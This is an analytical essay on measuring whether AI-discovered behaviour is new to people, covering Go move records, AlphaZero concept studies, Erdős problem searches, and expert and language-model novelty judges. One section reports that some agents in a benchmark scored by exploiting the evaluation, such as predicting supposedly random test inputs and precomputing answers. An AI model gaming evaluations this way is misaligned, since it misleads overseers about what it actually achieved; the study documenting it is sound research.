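So far the reference set has mostly come from the search itself. To show that a behaviour is new to people, it has to be compared with the record of what people have done, which is much larger, has gaps and isn't organised as a list of descriptors. Most work on this problem concerns board games, because players have kept unusually good records. Some researchers look for a move in old games, some estimate how likely a person would be to play it, and others compare how a neural network represents its own games with how it represents human ones. Mathematicians search the literature to check whether a proof is new.

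### Looking the move up

Professional Go suits a direct lookup because collectors have preserved tournament games move by move since the nineteenth century. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game, so the data cover roughly 98,000 games. In each game they found the first move that made the whole sequence so far different from every earlier game in the database. If that move is number $m$, the game's *Novelty Index* is

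$$N = 60 - m.$$

A game that leaves the record at move 10 scores 50, and one that follows old games until move 25 scores 35.

More than half of the first unprecedented moves came before move 10, and 99% of openings were unprecedented by move 21. The size of the game explains much of this. There are 361 × 360 × 359, or about 47 million, ways to play the first three moves, or nearly 6 million if rotations and mirror images of the board count as one. If two people placed stones at random, their first three moves would almost always be a sequence not found in a record of 98,000 games, which would give an index of 57 without any skill. Professionals' games match earlier ones for longer because professionals agree about which moves are good.

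A behaviour can therefore easily be new in the literal sense when the space of possibilities is large. Nearly every full game of Go is new, so the absence of an AI's game from the archives is hardly evidence of a new tactic. Even playing familiar moves in an unfamiliar order can produce a new sequence. Unlike a nearest-neighbour novelty score, the lookup also doesn't measure how far a sequence lies from the old ones. The same caution applies to any exact comparison with a human corpus. It would have applied to the comparison of agents' programs with Kaggle solutions if that had required identical code.

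The index also falls as records grow. Every game adds sequences to the database, so equally inventive later players must play more moves before reaching a sequence it doesn't contain. Shin and colleagues expected this decline and found it. Yet the index rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman Go programs in 2017. Players were leaving the record earlier even though it was larger than ever. This rise is much better evidence of a change in behaviour than a high index would be.

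Were the new moves any good? Shin and colleagues used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each human move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. Their Decision Quality Index is 100% minus that loss. If KataGo's move wins 55% of the time and the human's wins 52%, the human move scores 97%. They then fitted the regression

$$\text{DQI} = \beta_1 \cdot \text{After} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{Novel} + \beta_3 \cdot (\text{After} \times \text{Novel}) + \text{controls},$$

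where "After" is 1 for moves played after superhuman AI arrived, "Novel" is 1 for the move that took the game out of the record, and the controls allow for the player and the move number. The estimates were $\beta_1 = 0.598$, $\beta_2 = -0.608$ and $\beta_3 = 0.515$. Adding them up gives the average quality of each kind of move, compared with other moves before AI:

| | Before superhuman AI | After |
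|---|---|---|
| Move that leaves the record | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Moves outside the record used to lower a professional's winning chances by about 0.6 percentage points relative to other moves, and afterwards lowered them by about 0.1. Novel moves contributed more than known ones to the improvement in decision quality, but the regression still puts them slightly below the rest. Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported this as a larger contribution to decision quality itself. The regression also can't establish that novelty caused the improvement, a question that Shin and colleagues leave open.

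Players might have copied the new moves from programs, in which case the moves would be new to the human record without being human inventions. Shin and colleagues tested this by dropping every move that matched KataGo's choice, and novelty still rose. They also added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the database, dated just before superhuman AI arrived, and the trend hardly changed. Enlarging the reference set is the right kind of test, but this one is weak because 600,000 moves, at 60 moves a game, make only 10,000 games. Sequences diverge so fast that a professional could borrow an idea from a program without repeating any of those openings exactly.

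A looser comparison might catch such borrowing. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures how strongly control of one part of the board depends on control of another, regardless of the exact sequence of moves. By this measure, professionals' positions have become more like those of the engines since the arrival of AI. The paper also cites earlier work that linked AI in board games both to greater novelty and to convergence on fewer patterns. These findings are compatible because, if a hundred players take up the same new opening, the early adopters' games differ from previously recorded games after fewer moves, but the hundred players now play more like one another.

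### Estimating how likely a person would be to play it

A lookup can only answer yes or no, whereas a statistical model of human play can give a degree. Such a model assigns a probability to every legal move in a position. The *surprisal* of move $a$ in position $s$ is

$$S(a) = -\log_2 p_{\text{human}}(a \mid s),$$

measured in bits. A move with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another.

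The best-known figure of this kind is Google's estimate that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing AlphaGo's move 37, which is 13.3 bits. Google attributed the estimate only to "our data", but AlphaGo contained a model that could produce such an estimate. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes a network trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move.

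After 36 moves, about 325 of the board's 361 points are free, so a player choosing at random would pick any particular one with a probability of about 1 in 325, or 8.3 bits. By Google's figure, a human was about 30 times less likely than that to play move 37, so the model had learned that people actively avoid such moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) likewise describes the move as breaking conventions that Go players learn from a very young age.

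The human model also helped to choose AlphaGo's moves. In the version that Silver and colleagues describe, the program explores the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of the continuations the program has tried after that move, $P$ is the probability that a human would play it, and $N$ is the number of times the program has explored it. A move with a tiny $P$ gets a tiny bonus, so the program will keep returning to it only if the results are good. If the version that played Lee Sedol worked the same way, it chose move 37 even though its model of human play gave the move a low probability. The move would then have come from the search rather than from imitation, although that alone doesn't make it new to people.

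The move's probability of 1 in 10,000 (13.3 bits) doesn't show that it was new to people either, because an inspired human move can be just as improbable. If 10,000 players faced the same position, we should expect one of them to play the move. Google gave the same odds for move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee Sedol played to win.

The probability of a single move can also make it seem more unusual than it is. Suppose that 200 of the 325 free points each have a probability of 1 in 10,000. A human will then play one of these 200 moves 2% of the time, or about three times in a game of 150 moves if every position is similar. To support a claim that something unusual has happened, I would want the total probability of all moves at least as unlikely as the one played. In this example that is 2%, or 5.6 bits, which is much less surprising than the 13.3 bits for the single move.

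The estimate is also only as good as the model. Silver and colleagues' network correctly predicted the human move in 57.0% of the positions held out for testing, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. But that accuracy concerns the moves people are most likely to play, so it gives little reason to trust the model's smallest probabilities. One could test those by collecting a million moves that the model rates at 1 in 10,000 and checking whether people played about 100 of them. Even a good result would only show that the ratings were right on average, and the rating of one very strange move could still be badly wrong. In the forum thread *KataGo v1.15.x*, KataGo's developer expresses a similar doubt about a newer model of human play, saying it is unclear how far anyone can trust the network's estimate when it gives a move an extremely low probability.

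The result also depends on which humans the model represents. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, the newer model learned from players of many ranks and periods. Users can set it to predict amateur play at a given rank, or professional play in a given year as far back as 1800. *Extra Networks* gives the example of the 3-3 invasion, an early move into the corner, whose predicted use by professionals changes very sharply around 2017 and 2018. If the move's probability in some position rose from 0.1% to 20%, its surprisal would fall from 10 bits to 2.3. A model trained on games played after a discovery has spread will therefore understate how new it was at the time. A fair test of an AI's move needs a model trained on games played before anyone could have learned the move from the AI, and the report should state which players and period the model represents.

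All this requires many examples of human behaviour. For the evader in the yard, we would need records of thousands of people dodging round pillars before we could trust an estimated probability of 1 in 10,000.

### Comparing what the network represents

A new tactic may consist of a reason for choosing moves, which a list of the moves does not reveal, so some researchers look inside the network. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only from self-play, is a good subject because it had no human games to copy. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that its internal representations corresponded closely to many human chess concepts. AlphaZero had rediscovered much of what people already knew, which makes it difficult to identify what was new.

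In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to show that some of AlphaZero's behaviour was new to people. AlphaZero's neural network processes a chess position in a series of layers, each of which turns it into a list of numbers. Schut and colleagues fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's own games and the same number from grandmasters' games. For each layer and each set of games, they stacked the lists into a table and calculated its *rank*, the number of independent directions in which the lists vary.

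| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 8,269 dimensions, while this sample of human games spans 7,857. A space can't fit inside one with fewer dimensions, so AlphaZero's games must vary in at least 412 directions that the human sample doesn't cover. This is far from showing that AlphaZero has 412 new ideas.

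A direction may not correspond to anything a chess player would call an idea. A few bizarre positions can add directions, and the computed rank depends on how small a variation the researcher treats as zero. The reference set is also a sample of grandmaster games, not the whole human record. Schut and colleagues chose 17,184 positions so that the sample would exceed the 16,384 numbers in the largest layers. This prevents the sample size from capping the rank, but the rank could still grow with more positions. If another 100,000 human positions raised it from 7,857 to 8,300, the difference would disappear. Researchers can check for this by plotting the rank against the number of positions and seeing whether both curves level off.

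AlphaZero's games might also simply contain a greater variety of positions. Schut and colleagues reply that the rank of AlphaZero's games at the input is slightly lower than that of the human games. I don't think this rules the explanation out, because rank ignores how features combine. For example, with a row of three lamps, one set of examples might have a single lamp lit each time, while another contains every combination. Written as lists of zeros and ones, both sets have rank 3. But a unit deeper in a network that responds only when two lamps are lit together will vary across the second set and not the first. The second set can therefore have a higher rank inside the network even though both have the same rank at the input.

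A higher rank isn't necessary for novelty. If human games vary along directions A and B and AlphaZero's vary along B and C, both have rank 2, although only AlphaZero's vary along C. The comparison also leaves out any human idea that AlphaZero's network fails to represent, because all the representations come from that network. The ranks are best treated as a hint about where to look. Schut and colleagues used them this way, concentrating on layers 19 and 23.

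To extract candidate concepts, they took positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered. They then looked for a list of numbers $v$, as many of them zero as possible, that satisfies

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t,$$

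where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's representations of the better and worse lines. Roughly speaking, $v$ stands for something that the better line has more of throughout. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something.

Most of these candidates were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The *teachability* filter tested whether another program could learn the concept from examples. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of those positions and was tested on others. As a control, they also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these students improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. It is a good test of whether a concept is useful and general,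 but it doesn't show that the concept is new to people, who may already know things that the earlier version of AlphaZero had not learned.

The second filter compared each remaining concept with the two sets of games. Let $u_1^h, \dots, u_k^h$ be $k$ basis directions from the human games and $u_1^a, \dots, u_k^a$ the same number from AlphaZero's. The novelty score is the difference between the errors left over when each basis is used to reconstruct the concept as well as possible:

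$$\text{novelty}(v) = \min_{\beta}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\|^2.$$

Suppose a concept is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, and each set of games supplies one direction, $(1, 0)$ for the human games and $(0, 1)$ for AlphaZero's. The human direction misses the 0.8, so its error is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. AlphaZero's direction misses the 0.6, so its error is $0.6^2 = 0.36$. The novelty score is the difference, 0.28. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every value of $k$ that Schut and colleagues tried. This test removed 27.1% of the concepts that had survived the teachability filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, 24 passed the teachability filter and about 17 passed both tests.

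A positive score means that AlphaZero's games describe the concept better than human games do, not that the concept is absent from human games. A concept whose error is 0.05 with the human basis and 0.04 with AlphaZero's would pass, although the human basis captures nearly all of it. The concepts also came from AlphaZero's games, which probably gives AlphaZero's basis an advantage. I would trust the filter more if it also required the error with the human basis to be large, and if someone tested how many concepts extracted from human games it wrongly labels as new.

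In the final test, four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12 and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

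Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small to me. Eight concepts showed gains, three showed no change and two showed losses. If each concept counts once, the standard error must be at least 0.32. The gain would still be more than twice its standard error, so the improvement probably isn't luck, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with an error of 0.12.

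The cause of the grandmasters' improvement is less certain because their experiment, unlike the one with AI students, had no control group that studied random positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general. A grandmaster can also miss a move because it is hard to calculate, even if the idea behind it is old. The players gave more direct evidence of novelty when they called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural".

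In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, retreats it, and later gives up its queen for a long-term advantage that the pawn move made possible. Chess players have long known how to provoke a weakness and sacrifice a queen. Schut and colleagues attribute the novelty to how AlphaZero combines these ideas and the positions in which it does so. Whether this counts as a new concept depends on how finely we divide chess ideas, and we can't settle that with a calculation on the network's representations.

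The same caution applies to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, in which Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network of grandmaster strength. They detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper layers, whose representations they describe as "alien". New concepts could explain this drop, but so could known concepts encoded in an unfamiliar way.

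### Searching for earlier solutions

Systems that learn without human examples often rediscover what people already know before they find anything new. In *AI Finds A Way*, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalls that AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and discovered many of the *joseki*, the standard opening sequences that human players use. It then found variations that people hadn't known, and professionals now study them. Go players could tell the new sequences from the rediscovered ones because they know their joseki well, but making this distinction is often much harder in mathematics.

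OpenAI's model GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive wrongly described them on social media as open problems that the model had solved. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke correctly describe the work as locating existing solutions to problems that an online index had not marked as known.

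The index, which Thomas Bloom created, listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open at the end of that month. But "open" could only mean that nobody maintaining the list knew of a solution. Sawhney and Sellke explain that the solutions are scattered across many sources, and that mathematicians have wasted effort on problems whose decades-old solutions almost everyone had forgotten. Finding those solutions was useful, but it was a mistake to assume that a problem listed as open had never been solved.

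Curated collections have the same weakness. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of research problems, went through several rounds of checking but still contained a problem that had to be removed because the answer was already in the literature.

AI results that seem new sometimes turn out to match earlier work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted the entries in a community register of AI work on Erdős problems up to the end of June 2026. For 57 problems, AI had produced a result without significant human involvement and nobody had identified comparable earlier work. For another 24, somebody found comparable work afterwards. If the two groups don't overlap, that is 24 out of 81, or about 30%. The paper also describes a study in which researchers classified 13 problems as addressed. Five had seemingly new solutions, and eight had solutions already in the literature. These proportions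 depend heavily on which problems people chose and how hard they looked for earlier work. An entry in the register can also move from the first group to the second if somebody later finds comparable earlier work.

A search that finds nothing is still evidence, and its strength depends on how good the search is. Let $q$ be the probability, before anyone looks, that an earlier solution exists, and let $r$ be the probability that the search would find it. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that an earlier solution exists is

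$$\frac{q(1-r)}{q(1-r) + (1-q)}.$$

If $q$ is 30% and the search would find four out of five existing solutions, an unsuccessful search reduces the probability that a solution already exists to about 8%. If the search would find only half of them, the probability is still about 18%. To estimate $r$, the share of existing solutions the search would find, researchers could give the searcher problems with obscure published solutions and count how many of those solutions it finds.

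The novelty claim for Problem 728 on Bloom's list is a careful one. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first recognised Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution found. A forum participant called KoishiChan searched for an earlier solution and found none, which is more informative because KoishiChan had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved first. The paper adds that an earlier solution may still exist. The original problem was also vague, so people had to agree on what Erdős had meant before they could say what would count as an earlier solution.

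These cases are about checking novelty, and they are no reason to doubt that AI can solve open problems. It has since solved some famous ones. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) discusses an AI's solution to a problem that Erdős posed in 1946, about how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or disproof of his conjectured upper limit, and the AI disproved it. The problem's fame is evidence that the solution was new. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades and would have noticed an earlier solution, so $q$ was tiny before anyone searched. When few people have tried a problem, finding no earlier solution in the literature is much weaker evidence of novelty.

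Unpublished work can leave it unclear whether a solution is new, even when the problem is famous. Suppose an AI solves a famous problem, and a mathematician then says the company behind the AI had heard about an unpublished draft that used the same method, but the company denies having seen the draft.

Dated drafts, messages and records of what the AI had access to would be better evidence of where the idea came from than a literature search or a computer check of the proof. Neither side claims that the method was in the literature, and a computer check only shows whether the proof is correct.

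If the AI worked independently, as the company says, that matters for deciding who deserves credit, but whether the method was new to people depends on what the mathematician already knew. If the draft already contained the whole method, the method was new to the search but not new to people in Boden's historical sense, even though it was unpublished. If the draft contained only part of it, the AI's contribution could still be new to people.

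## Can experts or language models judge novelty reliably?

Many discoveries have no searchable record of comparable human attempts, so an expert or a language model has to read the solution and judge whether it is new. The expert relies on memory and the model on what it absorbed in training, and nobody can inspect either reference set. Their judgements are reliable only if different judges tend to agree and the judgements depend on novelty rather than on things that often accompany it, such as difficulty, polish or strangeness.

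### Expert ratings

Novelty ratings can change once somebody carries out the idea. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned research ideas about language processing to 43 researchers. Experts had written 19 ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the other 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could change experimental details but not the core method. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from scored the papers from 1 to 10, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with the earlier scores for the written ideas.

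| | Novelty, idea only | Novelty, after the experiments | Effectiveness, idea only | Effectiveness, after the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' ideas | 4.91 | 4.90 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| AI's ideas | 5.78 | 4.73 | 6.00 | 4.13 |

The AI's lead in novelty disappeared. The experts' ideas then scored slightly higher, though that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.59). The novelty scores of the AI's ideas fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas (p = 0.025). For most of the scores, an idea's rating beforehand was only weakly correlated with its rating afterwards.

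Effectiveness ratings changed because the experiments produced results, but the change in novelty ratings is harder to explain, since a method does not become less new by failing. Newly published work can't account for it, because it would have affected the experts' ideas just as much. Perhaps a method's resemblance to known ones is hard to see in a short proposal and becomes clear only when somebody writes the code, which would make the later rating the better one. Disappointing results may instead have pulled down every score, including novelty, and so biased the later rating. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes Si and colleagues' comment that reviewers of finished projects always consider the results, while reviewers of ideas often speculate. This is compatible with both explanations. Asking reviewers to name the closest earlier method would help to tell the two explanations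 apart, because a resemblance that somebody can name does not depend on how the experiment turned out.

Reviewers also disagree with one another at the same stage. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), the study that supplied the ideas for the later experiments, reports that reviewers for the 2021 NeurIPS machine-learning conference reached 66% consistency on a scale where guessing gives 50%. An automated reviewer from a system called the AI Scientist reached only 43.3%. That result is out of date because much stronger models have appeared, but the study's warning about agreement still applies. A model could agree with people more often than they agree with each other and still rely on a misleading cue, because its errors would be consistent instead of random.

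Another difficulty is that raters often judge something broader than novelty, as Google DeepMind's work on chess puzzles shows. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on puzzles from the chess site Lichess, then used reinforcement learning to reward positions with a single winning move and a solution that a chess program finds only after a deep search. Eight strong players rated ten puzzles from each of four sources from 0 to 3.

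| Source of puzzles | Creativity | Counter-intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.05 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| AI, chosen automatically by reward | 2.10 | 1.98 |
| AI, chosen with the help of experienced players | 2.48 | 2.12 |

The best AI puzzles scored 0.09 higher than the book puzzles on creativity, which is much less than the standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.39, so it is safer to treat the two groups as equal. The players also rated realism, difficulty and fun, but none of the five scales measured novelty, so a beautiful version of a familiar theme could earn full marks for creativity.

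Three well-known experts then reviewed a booklet of the AI's puzzles and chose their favourites. *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025) reports that they "rarely agreed" and that only one puzzle won praise from all three, in which White gives up both rooks to make room for a long queen move. The experts had different tastes, but they may still have agreed about which puzzles were new. One of them, for example, preferred positions that could arise from sensible play, which is a matter of realism.

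Some of their comments did concern novelty. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler said he had never seen one puzzle's combination of two old ideas, promoting a pawn to a knight instead of a queen and checkmating a king trapped by its own pieces. This is better evidence than a creativity score because it identifies what is supposed to be new, so others can look for an earlier example. Feng and colleagues made such checks easier by printing many of the booklet's puzzles beside their closest matches from Lichess. However, they found these matches by edit distance, which mostly counts changed pieces, so they could have missed a puzzle with the same idea in a different position. Lichess puzzles also come from ordinary games, whereas earlier examples of a composed theme are most likely to be in the literature of composed puzzles.

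### A model judge and 300 human labels

Experts are too slow and expensive to assess thousands of candidates, so researchers increasingly use language models as judges. Bhushan and colleagues tested how well this works before measuring the novelty of their agents' machine-learning programs. They divided each run into episodes, each beginning with a new plan and ending when the resulting code ran and earned a valid score. Three annotators, two master's students and one senior undergraduate, labelled 300 episodes by comparing each with the earlier ones in its run:

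- 0, routine: repeats an earlier approach with little or no change.
- 1, combinational: recombines parts that the agent has already used.
- 2, exploratory: adds something new within the same general approach.
- 3, hybrid: recombines old parts and adds a new one.
- 4, transformational: changes how the agent represents the problem or what it tries to optimise.

The majority label counted, and Bhushan and colleagues settled the cases without a majority. They measured the annotators' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

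$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the labels fell at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The annotators reached 0.724, so they disagreed about 28% as much as chance would predict. That is substantial agreement for such a subjective question, although a shared rubric and a joint training session probably helped.

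Bhushan and colleagues then compared the labels with automatic measures using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the episodes in the same order and −1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

| Automatic measure | Correlation with human labels |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.732 |
| Three other large models as judges | 0.685 to 0.703 |
| A smaller model, GPT-OSS-120B, as judge | 0.544 |
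| Distance to the nearest earlier episode | 0.637 |
| Distance to the average of the earlier episodes | 0.589 |
| Average distance to the earlier episodes | 0.503 |
| Two measures of how new the episode's concepts are | 0.508 and 0.539 |
| Cost of adding the episode to a similarity graph | −0.329 |

The distances are between *embeddings*, lists of numbers a language model produces to represent the plan and code. The nearest-neighbour distance did nearly as well as the best judges and better than the smallest judge, and it cost much less.

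The graph measure's correlation is negative because of how the measure is defined. The graph links episodes whose similarity exceeds 0.4, and a new episode scores one unit for itself plus the units for its links. If each link adds one unit, an episode that resembles five earlier ones scores 6 and an episode that resembles none scores 1. A high score therefore indicates familiarity. Reversing the sign gives a correlation of 0.329, which is still the weakest in the table.

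The correlation of 0.732 shows how similarly GPT-5 and the annotators applied the same five-level rubric, not whether the rubric captures novelty. It didn't depend heavily on the details of the prompt, since removing the examples, the special rules or the judging procedure left correlations between 0.684 and 0.712. Bhushan and colleagues also found no sign that GPT-5 favoured longer plans or code, and it didn't seem to favour its own work. Compared with another judge, DeepSeek V3.2, it rated its own episodes 0.13 points higher and a rival model's episodes 0.30 points higher.

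Part of the correlation may come from the order of the episodes. Novelty declined over the course of a run for both agents and people, so a judge that ignored the code and gave each episode a lower score than the last would also correlate with the human labels. Bhushan and colleagues found that the judge's errors did not depend on the episode's position, but a judge that had learned only the average decline could also pass that test. Calculating the correlation separately for second episodes, third episodes and so on would remove the effect of order.

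Spearman's correlation also ignores the overall level of the scores. If people label three episodes 0, 1 and 2 and a judge gives them 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1. This doesn't matter when ranking one agent's attempts, but it does when comparing the average novelty of two groups, as Bhushan and colleagues later did with agents and people.

### Comparing agents with human competitors

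To check whether the programs were new to people, the judge would have had to compare each one with every public human solution (or "notebook") for the same task. To reduce the number of comparisons, Bhushan and colleagues had a language model summarise every human and agent solution using the same prompt, then searched embeddings of the summaries for the human solutions closest to the agent's. GPT-5 then compared the agent's solution with these neighbours on six aspects, including the core algorithm, the data representation and how the solution divided up the problem.

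An aspect counted as different only if it differed from every retrieved human solution. If four retrieved solutions use deep learning and one uses gradient boosting, an agent that uses gradient boosting gets no credit for its algorithm. The resulting score ranges from 0, for a variant of a human solution, to 4, for a fundamentally different approach. Bhushan and colleagues used the same process to score medal-winning notebooks that people submitted after the competitions, but compared them only with earlier notebooks.

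| Solutions | Average novelty, 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| Bronze-medal humans | 0.29 |
| Silver-medal humans | 0.52 |
| Gold-medal humans | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B, in two agent systems | 0.80 and 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 1.42 |
| Agents' solutions to a different competition | 2.39 |

By this measure, GPT-5's solutions were almost twice as novel as those of gold medallists, and they were more novel on nine of the ten tasks. But only 21.25% of its runs reached medal level. Qwen3-32B's solutions did not differ significantly from the gold medallists' in novelty, and 10.85% of its runs in the AIDE agent system reached medal level. Among the human winners, by contrast, average novelty rose from bronze to silver to gold.

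The last row of the table is a control. Bhushan and colleagues took competent programs that agents had written for one competition and scored their novelty against the human solutions to another with a different type of data, as if somebody had entered an image classifier in a text competition. GPT-5's real entries scored well below these programs, so its novelty did not come from ignoring the task altogether. The control can't rule out milder forms of pointless difference, such as an odd preprocessing step that suits the data but does nothing useful. Solutions to the wrong problem get the highest scores on this scale, which is a good reason to report usefulness alongside novelty.

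The finding that agents were more novel than medal winners depends on a judge that nobody has checked against human labels for this comparison. The 300 existing labels concern differences between attempts in one run, whereas the comparison with people used a different prompt and scale and an extra retrieval step. Retrieval errors would tend to raise the agent's score, because the judge can't compare its solution with a human one that the search missed. The test for self-preference compared two AI models, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 treats machine-written and human-written solutions alike. Having experienced competitors label about 100 comparisons, half with human solutions and half with agents', would do much to settle the question.

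The human group was also unusual. People who submitted notebooks after a competition could read everyone else's published solutions and had good reason to reuse what worked, so their low novelty may reflect sound judgement about what to borrow rather than a lack of ideas. In one respect, though, the test was stricter for the agents, because they were compared with the full set of notebooks, while the human winners were compared only with earlier ones.

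### Three novel approaches in 252 solutions

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, set a much higher bar. They gave seven leading models 36 tasks, such as speeding up a program or training a model, and ran each model three times per task. They kept the best-scoring solution of each three, which left 252. Claude Opus 4.8 read the changes to the code, the history of edits and the agent's journal, and placed every solution in one of eight categories:

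- adjusting numerical settings;
- changing the training data or the training signal;
- replacing a naive method with a textbook one;
- stacking several known techniques;
- searching for an answer and writing it directly into the code;
- exploiting the evaluation;
- a novel approach;
- anything else.

The most common category was stacking known techniques, with 111 solutions (44%). Li and colleagues manually reviewed every solution the judge labelled novel and kept the label for three (1.2%). The judge classified 16 solutions (6.3%) as exploiting the evaluation, for example by predicting the test's supposedly random inputs and preparing the answers in advance.

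The three novel solutions used familiar components in unexpected ways. One task was to ruin an image classifier by flipping as few bits in its stored numbers as possible. The usual method searches for the most damaging bits one at a time, but LongCat-2.0 identified a small group in the network's normalisation layers that acts as a bottleneck. However, one example of novelty in the judge's instructions was turning a bit-flipping attack into an analysis of which weight would make the network collapse. This is so close to LongCat-2.0's solution that the judge may have rated the solution novel because it matched the example.

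Reviewing only the candidates labelled novel removes false alarms but can't recover missed cases. The instructions made misses more likely by telling the judge to choose an ordinary category whenever it was uncertain, on the grounds that calling standard work novel is the worse mistake. Three is therefore a count of confirmed cases, and the true number could be higher. To find out how much higher, reviewers could read a random sample of the rest. Suppose they read 50 of the other 249 and found nothing novel. If 13 of the 249 were in fact novel, the probability of missing all of them would be

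$$\binom{236}{50} \Big/ \binom{249}{50} \approx 0.05,$$

so even this check could not comfortably exclude a total of 16 novel solutions, the same as the number of shortcuts.

The comparison between 3 and 16 is uneven for two further reasons. Novel solutions had to pass both the judge and a human reviewer, while shortcuts were labelled by the judge alone. Keeping only the best-scoring run of three also favours shortcuts, because they exist to raise the score, while new methods may not yet work well. The other 504 runs might contain more novel approaches. Li and colleagues' figures are good evidence that high scores in these tasks rarely came from new methods, but weaker evidence about how often the agents tried new methods.

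Li and colleagues' result is compatible with Bhushan and colleagues' finding. GPT-5's average of 1.42 lies between "incremental" and "partially novel", so most of its solutions would probably not count as new by Li and colleagues' criteria. The studies also use different reference sets. A technique from the research literature that no competitor had used would be new compared with the notebooks, but Li and colleagues' judge would call it standard if a competent practitioner would recognise it.

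### An expert on the Unique Games proof

Newer models have overtaken all those tested in both studies, so neither result shows what current systems can do. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known problems in theoretical computer science. The conjecture holds, roughly, that a certain problem of satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is acceptable (*As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof*, Quanta Magazine, 2026). In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a scheme for representing information with built-in redundancy.

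This judgement is credible because it is specific. Moshkovitz compared the construction with two known codes, the long code and the short code, and found that it was neither. Someone who wants to challenge the claim of novelty can look for an earlier paper with the same recursive construction. The AI's paper also contains more direct proofs of the conjecture's main applications, and Moshkovitz still suspects that a more natural proof exists using another code.

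It was still one expert's view on the night after the release. According to Aaronson, apparently nobody had yet understood the proofs OpenAI published that day. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Moshkovitz also found many of its citations irrelevant, which makes it harder to trace where the ideas came from. Further reading could show that the work is a disguised version of something older.

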